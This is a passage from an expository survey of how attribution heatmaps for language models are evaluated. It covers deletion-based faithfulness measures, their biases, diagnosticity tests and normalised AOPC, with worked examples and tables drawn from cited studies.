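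Networks can also get different heatmaps when they have the same architecture and give identical answers. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of two LSTMs by hand so that each detects whether a string of letters contains certain pairs, such as an *a* followed at any distance by a *b*. One network counts the letters and pairs in the string so far. The other moves between a fixed set of states. For the string "acb", the answer depends on both the *a* and the *b*. Gradient × input highlighted both letters in the counting network, but only the *b* in the other.

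Hao measured the difference by repeatedly removing the highest-scored letter until the string no longer contained any of the pairs. With integrated gradients, this required removing 47.5% of the string for the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%. For the other network it required removing 94.9%, hardly better than the 96.1% for random removal. Ranking the two by heatmap quality would favor the counting network, even though their answers are indistinguishable. Hao points out that the problem is worse with a trained model, because nobody knows in advance which kind of mechanism it has learned or whether the attribution method can handle it.

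## Deletion tests within one model

Researchers can also score a heatmap without a reference marking. In a deletion test, they remove the words that the heatmap scores highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If those words influenced the answer, removing them should make the answer less probable. Hao's test was a deletion test that removed letters from a string. The procedure works on any model that outputs probabilities.

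### One test, step by step

Suppose a model answers "What is the meaning of life?" with "happiness", with probability 0.60. The heatmap ranks the question's words in the order "meaning", "life", "what", "of", "is", "the". The table shows invented probabilities for "happiness" after removing the top-ranked words, and after keeping only those words.

| Top-ranked words | Probability without them | Fall | Probability with only them | Fall |
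|---|---|---|---|---|
| meaning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| meaning, life | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| the above and "what" | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| the above and "of" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| the above and "is" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, so lower is better. For "meaning" and "life" together, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.10.

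Both numbers depend on how many words the researcher removes. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) therefore averages the falls over several removal sizes, which gives 0.48 for comprehensiveness and 0.11 for sufficiency here. ERASER, the benchmark that introduced the two measures, averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Reversing the heatmap's word ranking would swap the two averages, because removing the lowest-ranked words first is the same as keeping the highest-ranked ones. Comprehensiveness would be 0.11 and sufficiency 0.48.

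The RISE deletion score, from research on images, is the area under the same curve, so lower is better. In the example, it is the average remaining probability, 0.12. When both use the same steps, the RISE score and the AOPC add up to the original probability of 0.60.

RISE uses only the ranking of the words. It would not change if the score for "life" fell from 0.40 to 0.11, because "life" would still rank second. MAS (magnitude aligned scoring) also accounts for how well the sizes of the scores match the changes in the output.

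### CAGE's deletion results

Walker and Ewetz used RISE and MAS to test CAGE, their method for counting influence that passes through the reasoning trace. They replaced the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens one sentence at a time, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measured the probability of the model's original output after each step.

The tests used 500 examples from each of three datasets. MorehopQA questions take several steps, such as finding a film's director in a passage and counting the letters between the first and last letters of her first name. In Facts, the model reads nine claims from Wikipedia and lists three of them, and the heatmap explains two of those three. Math consists of the arithmetic problems with filler sentences described earlier.

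Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual heatmap of direct influence for each of five attribution methods, on two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. It lowered the RISE score of Qwen 8B on MorehopQA from 0.305 to 0.230 when the underlying method was sentence replacement, and that of Llama 8B on Math from 0.429 to 0.412 when it was integrated gradients. Some gains were negligible, such as from 0.185 to 0.184 for context length probing with Qwen 8B on Facts.

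The 120 comparisons are not independent, since RISE and MAS score the same deletions and every method explains the same prompts. Within each comparison, though, the model, the prompts and the way of deleting sentences were the same, and only the heatmap differed. Such a consistent result is therefore good evidence for the limited conclusion that CAGE was better than direct attribution at ranking the sentences whose removal mattered most near the top.

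This conclusion applies to attribution methods, not to the models. With CAGE and integrated gradients, Qwen 8B scored 0.196 on Math and Llama 8B scored 0.412, but the two models can respond differently to the same deletion for reasons unrelated to their heatmaps.

Even within one model, the test may favor some methods. Sentence replacement, for example, alters the prompt in the same way the test does. On Math with Llama 8B, its direct heatmaps scored 0.285, far better than the 0.429 for integrated gradients (lower is better), but part of that lead may come from this similarity.

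Deletion tests can also disagree with tests that have a known answer. On Math with Qwen 8B, the direct heatmaps from integrated gradients had the best attribution coverage of the five methods, and sentence replacement had the worst. But sentence replacement did slightly better on RISE, the deletion test, with 0.195 against 0.204 (lower is better). A heatmap gets high coverage by spreading its scores evenly over all the useful sentences, and a good RISE score by ranking the most influential ones first.

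Walker and Ewetz also tested CAGE's design on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 8B. They conclude that CAGE consistently does worse if the influences on each token no longer have to add up to 1. Dropping this rule worsened the RISE score from 0.186 to 0.212 with sentence replacement, but improved it slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, when they combined attention with integrated gradients. The second difference is too small to favour either version, but it doesn't support their claim that the effect is consistent.

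### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deletion tests is that they feed the model text unlike anything in its training data. Removing "meaning" from the running example leaves "What is the of life?". If the probability of "happiness" then falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the cause could be the missing information, the broken grammar or both.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, argue that a model is unlikely to process a damaged sentence the way it processes the original. Its behaviour on the damaged sentence may therefore be misleading evidence of how it reached its answer on the original.

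Comparing methods on a single model doesn't remove this problem. A heatmap could get the best score by highlighting the words the sentence needs to make sense, even if the original answer depended very little on them.

Deletion tests can also fail to separate a real heatmap from a random one. Zhao and Aletras give the example of a medical abstract about aliskiren, a drug for high blood pressure. They used DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity on a blank input. Its heatmap got a comprehensiveness of 0.813, on a scale adjusted for the effect of a blank input, while random scores got 0.853. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the cause was repetition among DeepLIFT's top words, which included several copies of "aliskiren", "from" and "in". The random selection was more varied and may have removed more information.

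### Plausible replacements

One reply to the objection is to replace words instead of deleting them. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict words that fit the gaps. Their method starts from random scores and repeats three steps:

1. It replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. It measures how much the probability of the model's original next token falls.
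3. It raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others, by an amount that depends on the fall.

The method stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the original next token is still among the model's top three predictions.

ReAGent uses these replacements to compute a heatmap, but a deletion test could use them too. The text would be more natural, but a good replacement can put back the information the test was supposed to remove. For example, RoBERTa might well fill the gap in "What is the ___ of life?" with "meaning". The output would then hardly change, even if the model had relied heavily on that word.

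Zhao and Shan's own comparison gives little support to the idea that plausible replacements make better heatmaps. Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary gave better comprehensiveness scores than using RoBERTa's predictions on all six models they tested, and better sufficiency scores on four. RoBERTa's clearest advantage was speed. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the method stopped after an average of 244 steps with RoBERTa, compared with 4,041 with random tokens.

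### Soft perturbation

Another reply is to damage the input less abruptly. Zhao and Aletras leave every word in place but set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. To test comprehensiveness, they zero each number with a probability equal to the word's score, so "meaning", with a score of 0.90, loses about 90% of its numbers and "the", with 0.05, loses about 5%. To test sufficiency, they keep each number with that probability instead.

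Soft perturbation also uses more of the heatmap. It can distinguish a heatmap that scores the top two words 0.90 and 0.40 from one that scores them 0.90 and 0.89, which ordinary deletion of those two words can't do.

Zhao and Shan adapted the two measures, called Soft-NC and Soft-NS, to models that generate text. Such a model divides its probability among tens of thousands of tokens, and they found that almost any perturbation made the probability of the original token collapse. They therefore compare the whole distributions p and p′ before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

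H = (1/√2) · √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² ]

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The scores are then

Soft-NC = H(removed) / H(blank)

Soft-NS = max(0, H(blank) − H(kept)) / H(blank)

where "blank" is an input with every embedding set to zero. If the blank input shifts the prediction by 0.8, removing the important words shifts it by 0.4 and keeping them shifts it by 0.2, then Soft-NC is 0.5 and Soft-NS is 0.75. Higher is better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

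Soft perturbation only partly answers the objection, because a word with half its embedding missing is not a natural input either. Huang and Chan acknowledge the same problem in their own version, which is closer to ordinary deletion than Zhao and Aletras's original because it randomly keeps or zeroes each word's entire embedding.

### Training with missing words

A more thorough solution is to train the model on inputs with gaps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They replace a varying share of the training tokens with a mask token and train the model to reconstruct the originals. When a test later masks a word, the model has already trained on inputs like this and doesn't have to extrapolate.

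Madsen and colleagues call this condition validity and treat it as one of two requirements for a faithful explanation. The other is agreement, which means that the scores correctly predict what happens when the input changes. Training with masks provides validity for masked words but does not guarantee agreement. For instance, if a prompt states a fact twice, masking one statement at a time still gives misleading scores.

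Madsen and colleagues credit earlier work from 2024 with introducing masks when fine-tuning an existing model, and they extend the idea to training from scratch. This takes a lot of compute, since Steerling-8B's initial training used 1.2 trillion tokens and another 150 billion followed. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. But their solution applies only to models trained this way, so it can't make ordinary deletion tests on Llama or Qwen more reliable.

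### Heatmaps that keep more words

Soft perturbation also introduces a bias toward heatmaps with higher scores. A word's score sets the probability of keeping it in the sufficiency test and of removing it in the comprehensiveness test. A heatmap with higher scores therefore keeps more words in the first test, so the output stays closer to the original, and removes more words in the second, so the output changes more. Raising every score can improve both results without making the heatmap more accurate.

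Huang and Chan found this pattern on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows some of the methods they compared. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking out a token's representation. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with a measure of attention.

| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
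| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores come second on Soft-NS, well ahead of integrated gradients, because they keep more than four times as many words.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

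(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. With a target of 0.5, every heatmap keeps half the words on average. The table shows the correction applied to three invented heatmaps of a four-word prompt.

| Heatmap | Original scores | Words kept before | α | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 |
| B | 0.81, 0.49, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 |
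| A with every score halved | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.70, 0.62, 0.42, 0.26 |

After the correction, all three heatmaps keep two words on average, and A and B get identical results. The halved version of A gets a different result, even though its scores have the same proportions as A's. Its corrected scores are closer together, so it would keep the top word less often and the bottom word more often than A. The result can therefore still depend on the scale of the original scores.

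Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over five datasets for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and higher is better throughout.

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Mistral, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
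| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

Random scores now come last on sufficiency for both models, as they should. No method dominates on sufficiency, where seven of the nine score within 0.02 of one another on each model.

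Grad-ELLM has the highest comprehensiveness on both models, but the evidence that it is better than the other methods is weak. On Mistral, it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003, and random scores beat two of the methods. On Llama, its lead depends on one dataset, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), where it scored 2.398. A score can exceed 1 when removing words shifts the prediction further than a blank input does. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM always scored below 0.8 and averaged 0.55, compared with 0.57 for value zeroing. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing, separately for each dataset and model, how many of the model's layers it would use, based on the same kind of score.

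ReAGent did much better in Zhao and Shan's tests, where it had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. But those tests used the uncorrected measures, so the number of words kept may have affected the ranking. Huang and Chan's result isn't a fair test of ReAGent either, because they limited it to 32 steps per run to save time, while Zhao and Shan allowed thousands.

With Llama on one set of film reviews, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50% to 65% of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the heatmaps rank the top words badly.

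### Fixed and dynamic routing

Removing a word from a transformer's input takes away the word's content and also makes the model recalculate its attention weights, so the remaining words can gain influence. For instance, removing "meaning" from the running example may increase the last position's attention to "life".

Huang and Chan call this ordinary version of the test dynamic routing. It produced the results above, and it measures how well the model performs without a word. In their alternative, fixed routing, they save the attention weights from the original prompt and reuse them on the altered one, so the output changes mainly because content is missing. This measures what the word contributed to the original computation.

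The choice between dynamic and fixed routing affects which method looks best. With dynamic routing on Llama, Grad-ELLM ranks first of nine methods on comprehensiveness and value zeroing ranks eighth. With fixed routing, value zeroing ranks first and Grad-ELLM ranks seventh.

### Testing the measures

Different deletion measures can rank the same heatmaps in opposite ways. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) shows this with four heatmaps of the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked the heatmap from LIME last, while a measure based on how many words must be removed to change the model's answer ranked it first.

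To decide which measures to trust, they introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two heatmaps higher. Since nobody knows how faithful a given heatmap is, they paired each real heatmap with one made of random scores and assumed that the real one was better. A measure that ranked heatmaps at random would be right half the time.

The tests covered six measures on BERT and a convolutional network, a simpler kind of text classifier, using 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset.

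| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (whether probability rises as words return) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of scores with probability | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% |

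The last measure does badly because removing one word rarely changes the answer, so most pairs end in a tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute, at most five extra runs of the model for each heatmap.

Scoring real heatmaps above random ones is a weak test of a measure, which may pass it and still be unable to rank two reasonable heatmaps. The test may also favour deletion measures, because some of the "real" heatmaps came from LIME and word omission, which also work by altering the input.

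Zhao and Aletras later got weaker results when they repeated the test with BERT-type models on four datasets. Diagnosticity was only 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, so random scores usually did at least as well as the real heatmap. Their soft versions did better, with 0.529 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 for sufficiency, but only the first was above one half. The reason for the gap between the two studies is unclear, because they shared only two datasets and one attribution method, integrated gradients, and Zhao and Aletras adjusted both measures for the effect of a blank input. The bias that Huang and Chan identified may have lowered the soft scores, since random heatmaps can keep far more words than real ones.

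*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extended diagnosticity to explanations written in words. Random text would be too easy to reject, so Zaman and Srivastava change the facts stored in a model to create explanations that are wrong for a known reason. For example, one altered model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that fits one model is unfaithful to the other.

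None of the seven measures tested beat the 0.5 baseline on every task and model. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning beat it most reliably, with a significant result in five of eight cases. Some failures may come from the alterations, which often didn't have the intended effect in the task about capital cities.

Measures that recorded only whether the answer changed did much worse than those that recorded how much its probability changed. One test replaces the whole reasoning trace with dots. On the fact-checking task with Qwen 2.5, its diagnosticity was 0.008 when it counted changed answers and 0.824 when it used probabilities. The probability version scored 0.280 on the same task with Google's Gemma 2, so a measure that works well on one model can do worse than chance on another.

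## Why deletion scores from different models are not on one scale

A deletion test can show which of two heatmaps better ranks the words that one model relied on. Across models, however, a higher comprehensiveness score does not necessarily mean more faithful heatmaps. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that two models can receive different scores even when both heatmaps are perfect.

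### Perfect heatmaps with different scores

Their first example uses two models that multiply four inputs by fixed weights and add the results. The weights are spread out in one model (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and concentrated in the other (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). When every input is 1, both models output 1.0, and each input contributes exactly its weight. The weights are therefore the correct attribution scores, and a deletion test should remove the inputs in order of weight.

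| Inputs removed, largest weight first | Fall in the spread-out model | Fall in the concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The concentrated model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs. It also has a better sufficiency score, 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be good, but they think researchers should measure it separately. The two models have the same architecture, so deletion scores can differ even when the design doesn't.

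The way a model combines its inputs matters too. Two further models use logical operations:

- OR model: 0.7 × (*x₁* or *x₂*) + 0.3 × (*x₃* or *x₄*)
- AND model: 0.7 × (*x₁* and *x₂*) + 0.3 × (*x₃* and *x₄*)

A prompt that states the same fact twice resembles the OR model, because deleting one statement doesn't change the answer. A prompt that includes "3 boxes of 4 pens" resembles the AND model, because deleting either number makes the multiplication impossible.

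No simple formula gives the correct attribution scores for these two models, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of removing the inputs and recorded the lowest and highest averages. The last column below, derived from the same formulas, gives the average over all 24 orders, which is what a random heatmap would score.

| Model | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
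| Spread-out | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.83 |

The worst possible heatmap of the AND model scores 0.65, which beats the best possible heatmap of the OR model at 0.60.

### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

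After rescaling, the correct heatmaps for the spread-out and concentrated models both score 1 on comprehensiveness. Rescaling also makes a single score easier to interpret. If a heatmap scores 0.25 and the lower limit is 0.10, the normalised score is 0.75 when the upper limit is 0.30, but only 0.21 when it is 0.80.

Normalisation fixes the two ends of the scale but not the score of a random heatmap, which can still differ between models that combine words differently. In the table above, random orders have an average normalised score of 0.50 for both linear models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A normalised score of 0.60 is therefore well above chance for the OR model but below chance for the AND model.

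To find the exact limits, a program has to account for every order of removal. *N* words can be removed in *N*! orders, which is about 479 million for 12 words. Many orders pass through the same sets of remaining words, so the program can save work by storing the model's output for each set. There are only 4,096 such sets for 12 words, but about a billion for 30.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which follows only the most promising orders:

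1. Start with the full text.
2. Extend each stored order by every word not yet removed, and run the model on each result.
3. Keep the *B* orders with the largest total fall so far, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until no words are left.

A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the smallest falls. The two searches together need about *B* × *N*² runs of the model.

A narrow beam can miss the true limit when words matter only in combination. With *B* = 1, the search removes whichever input lowers the output most at each step. In the OR model, no single removal has any effect, so the search must break a four-way tie. If it starts with *x₃*, it removes *x₄* next, which lowers the output by 0.3, and it finishes with an average of 0.40 instead of 0.60. An upper limit that is too low makes every heatmap of that model look better than it is. Edin and colleagues therefore keep doubling *B*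 until the limits stop changing.

### Twelve classifiers

To see how much the limits vary in trained networks, Edin and colleagues tested twelve public classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), RoBERTa and GPT-2. The classifiers were trained on five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 contain reviews to label as positive or negative, AG-News contains news articles to sort by topic, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether one follows from the other.

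On 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the exact upper limit of the deletion score averaged about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB. A perfect heatmap for the RoBERTa model could therefore score far below a mediocre one for the BERT model. The classifiers differ in both base model and training data, so this comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

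They then used beam search on longer texts to check whether normalisation changes rankings. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the raw and normalised rankings, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 1 means normalisation left the ranking unchanged.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
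|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept their order and some methods changed places. The largest change was on AG-News, where the correlation between the comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. The figure of 0.25 is imprecise because only three of the classifiers were trained on AG-News, and with three models a single swapped pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

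Normalising can change the order of methods, even though every method has the same limits on a given input, because scores are averaged over inputs. Suppose method A scores 0.50 and 0.20 on two texts, and method B scores 0.40 and 0.25. A has the higher raw average. If the limits are 0.10 to 0.90 for the first text and 0.10 to 0.30 for the second, the normalised scores are 0.50 and 0.50 for A, and 0.38 and 0.75 for B, so B has the higher normalised average.

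Edin and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that compared raw scores across models, including the work by Resck, Raimundo and Poco on training classifiers with human rationales. They showed that such comparisons are unreliable, but they did not rerun the studies, so they did not show that any particular conclusion is false. On the three review datasets, comprehensiveness ranked the models almost the same way before and after normalisation, so some of the earlier rankings may well hold, though those based on sufficiency are more doubtful.

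Long texts are probably less affected. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a few words of a long text, so most removals have no effect and the limits of every model approach 0 and 1. If a prediction depended entirely on one word in a hundred, the limits would be 0.01 and 1.00. A reasoning trace might not fit this pattern, because many of its steps can matter to the answer.

### The gap that normalisation leaves

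Some models still score higher than others after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, all the methods had clearly higher normalised comprehensiveness on a BERT model than on a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through every part of a transformer, scored 0.75 on BERT and 0.44 on RoBERTa.

Architecture is an unlikely cause, because RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT and differs mainly in its initial training and tokeniser. Edin and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this RoBERTa model processes text in a way that breaks the assumptions of current attribution methods, such as that features act independently.

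The upper limit is defined so that a search can always find an order that reaches it. The score of 0.44 for the RoBERTa model therefore means that DecompX did not find a good ranking of the words, not that none exists. The cause could be something unusual in the model, a weakness in the method that doesn't show up with other models, or a poor fit between the two. A higher chance level for the BERT model, as in the AND example, could also explain part of the gap.

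*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives evidence that such a poor fit can occur in attention, through a problem called attention self-repair. If two tokens carry the same information and the model attends less to one of them, the softmax function shifts weight to the other, so the output hardly changes. The gradient for each token is then close to zero, even though the model depends on the pair. The paper's modified way of computing gradients scored input features better than existing gradient methods did. A model that relies heavily on duplicated information could therefore get poor heatmaps from one gradient method and good ones from another.

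### The cost for a reasoning trace

Computing the limits takes much more computation than the deletion test itself. With a beam size of 5 and a BERT model of 110 million parameters, Edin and colleagues needed about a minute for a text with 100 features and about ten minutes for one with 512 tokens. The AG-News classifiers needed a beam size of 1,000, even though the articles were shorter than many Yelp reviews. Edin and colleagues think this may be because several words have to be deleted together before the prediction changes.

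For a reasoning trace, the cost depends mainly on the size of the units:

| Trace | Beam | Approximate runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sentences | 5 | 4,500 |
| 30 sentences | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 5 | 500 million |

For one trace from one model, 4,500 runs take 45 seconds at 100 runs a second, and 500 million take about 58 days. Normalising a long trace is therefore practical by sentence but not by token. Sentence limits apply only to heatmaps that score whole sentences, and a trace with many repeated or interdependent steps could need a wide beam.

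*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a normalisation that takes less computation. It rescales the log-likelihood of an answer between its value with the full prompt and its value with an empty one. This needs only two extra runs and corrects for differences in overall confidence between models. It would not change the scores of the four toy models, because they all output 1 with every input present and 0 with none.

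### Deletion scores for generative models

The classifiers in the normalisation experiment had at most 124 million parameters, and none of them generated text. Later studies have used deletion tests on much larger models, and some of their comparisons are more reliable than others.

The safest approach is to compare attribution methods within each model, as Walker and Ewetz did in their tests of CAGE. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) does the same with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Its gradient-based method was significantly better than the strongest alternative in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Differences between the models' limits can't explain that result, because each comparison uses a single model.

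Averaging raw scores over models is riskier, because it gives more weight to models whose scores are larger. *Noiser* (2025) reports raw scores for ten methods on six models and then averages them. On one dataset, the paper's own method scored 6.81 on Qwen2-0.5B and 3.18 on Qwen2-1.5B. It came first on each of the six models, so its lead doesn't depend on the averaging. Gradient × input and integrated gradients each beat the other on three models, but gradient × input ranks higher in the average, with 2.40 against 2.25. Eight of the ten methods have the same score to four decimal places on two sizes of Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

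Comparisons between models are central to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026). Its scores are raw, although two of the researchers, Maistro and Ruotsalo, also worked on normalised AOPC. The team removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and measured how this affected the LIME heatmaps. The table shows Llama-3 8B on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions.

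| Attention layers removed | Accuracy of answers | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one attention layer left accuracy almost unchanged but cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was most of the way back to its original value. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that removing attention layers can make explanations less faithful and that measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this.

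In the toy models, spreading reliance over more inputs lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency, even though both heatmaps were perfect. The raw scores of the model with one layer missing show the same pattern, so its heatmaps may be worse or it may rely on more words. Finding the limits for each version of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

Tropeano and colleagues also note that a less confident model tends to score lower on both measures. If removing the important words lowers two models' probabilities to 0.50, a model that started at 0.95 falls by 0.45, while one that started at 0.60 falls by only 0.10.

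Comprehensiveness can vary widely even in a model that can't do the task. At every level of pruning in the paper's summary, Llama-2 7B labelled film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.491, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Its comprehensiveness on those reviews ranged from −0.012 with 12 layers removed to 0.246 with 16 removed.

### When criteria disagree about the same heatmaps

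Normalisation assumes that comprehensiveness or sufficiency is the right thing to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that reasonable criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Its example is a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The paper compares three heatmaps, calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness from each heatmap's two highest-scored inputs.

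| Scores of the four inputs | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input. In this example, it is the average squared difference between each input's score and the drop in the model's output when that input alone is removed. Each heatmap ranks first on one criterion. The heatmap that exactly predicts the effect of removing each input alone ranks last on the other two criteria, because the inputs interact when two are removed together.

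Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to test, which model responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine these choices, and the right ones depend on what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with the reasons that US lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. The equal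 split is a reasonable account of responsibility, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

To compare the criteria, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them in a common form. They accept a rewritten version if it equals

*a* × (original score) + *b*

where *a* is positive, and *a* and *b* are the same for every explanation of a given output. This guarantees that both versions rank those explanations identically. The constants may differ between inputs and between models, although they are simply 1 and 0 in most of the worked examples.

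Normalised AOPC fits this form. Its *a* is 1 divided by the distance between the limits, and its *b* is minus the lower limit divided by the same distance. Raw and normalised AOPC therefore always rank two heatmaps of the same output the same way, but they can rank two models differently. A criterion can thus be sound for choosing between heatmaps without having a common scale across models. The claim about models is an inference, because Shanklin and colleagues compare only explanations of one output. The changed model rankings on AG-News are an example of the disagreement it predicts.

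### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about a model only if the methods share underlying choices, such as the baseline and the way of altering the input. The same reasoning applies when comparing two models. The middle column below summarises the checklist, and the last column extends it to these comparisons.

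| Items | What a study should report | What a comparison of models also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output explained | The same text explained in each model |
| 2 | The units scored and how they are displayed | The same words or sentences as units |
| 3–4 | The baseline and how features are removed | A replacement that affects each model similarly |
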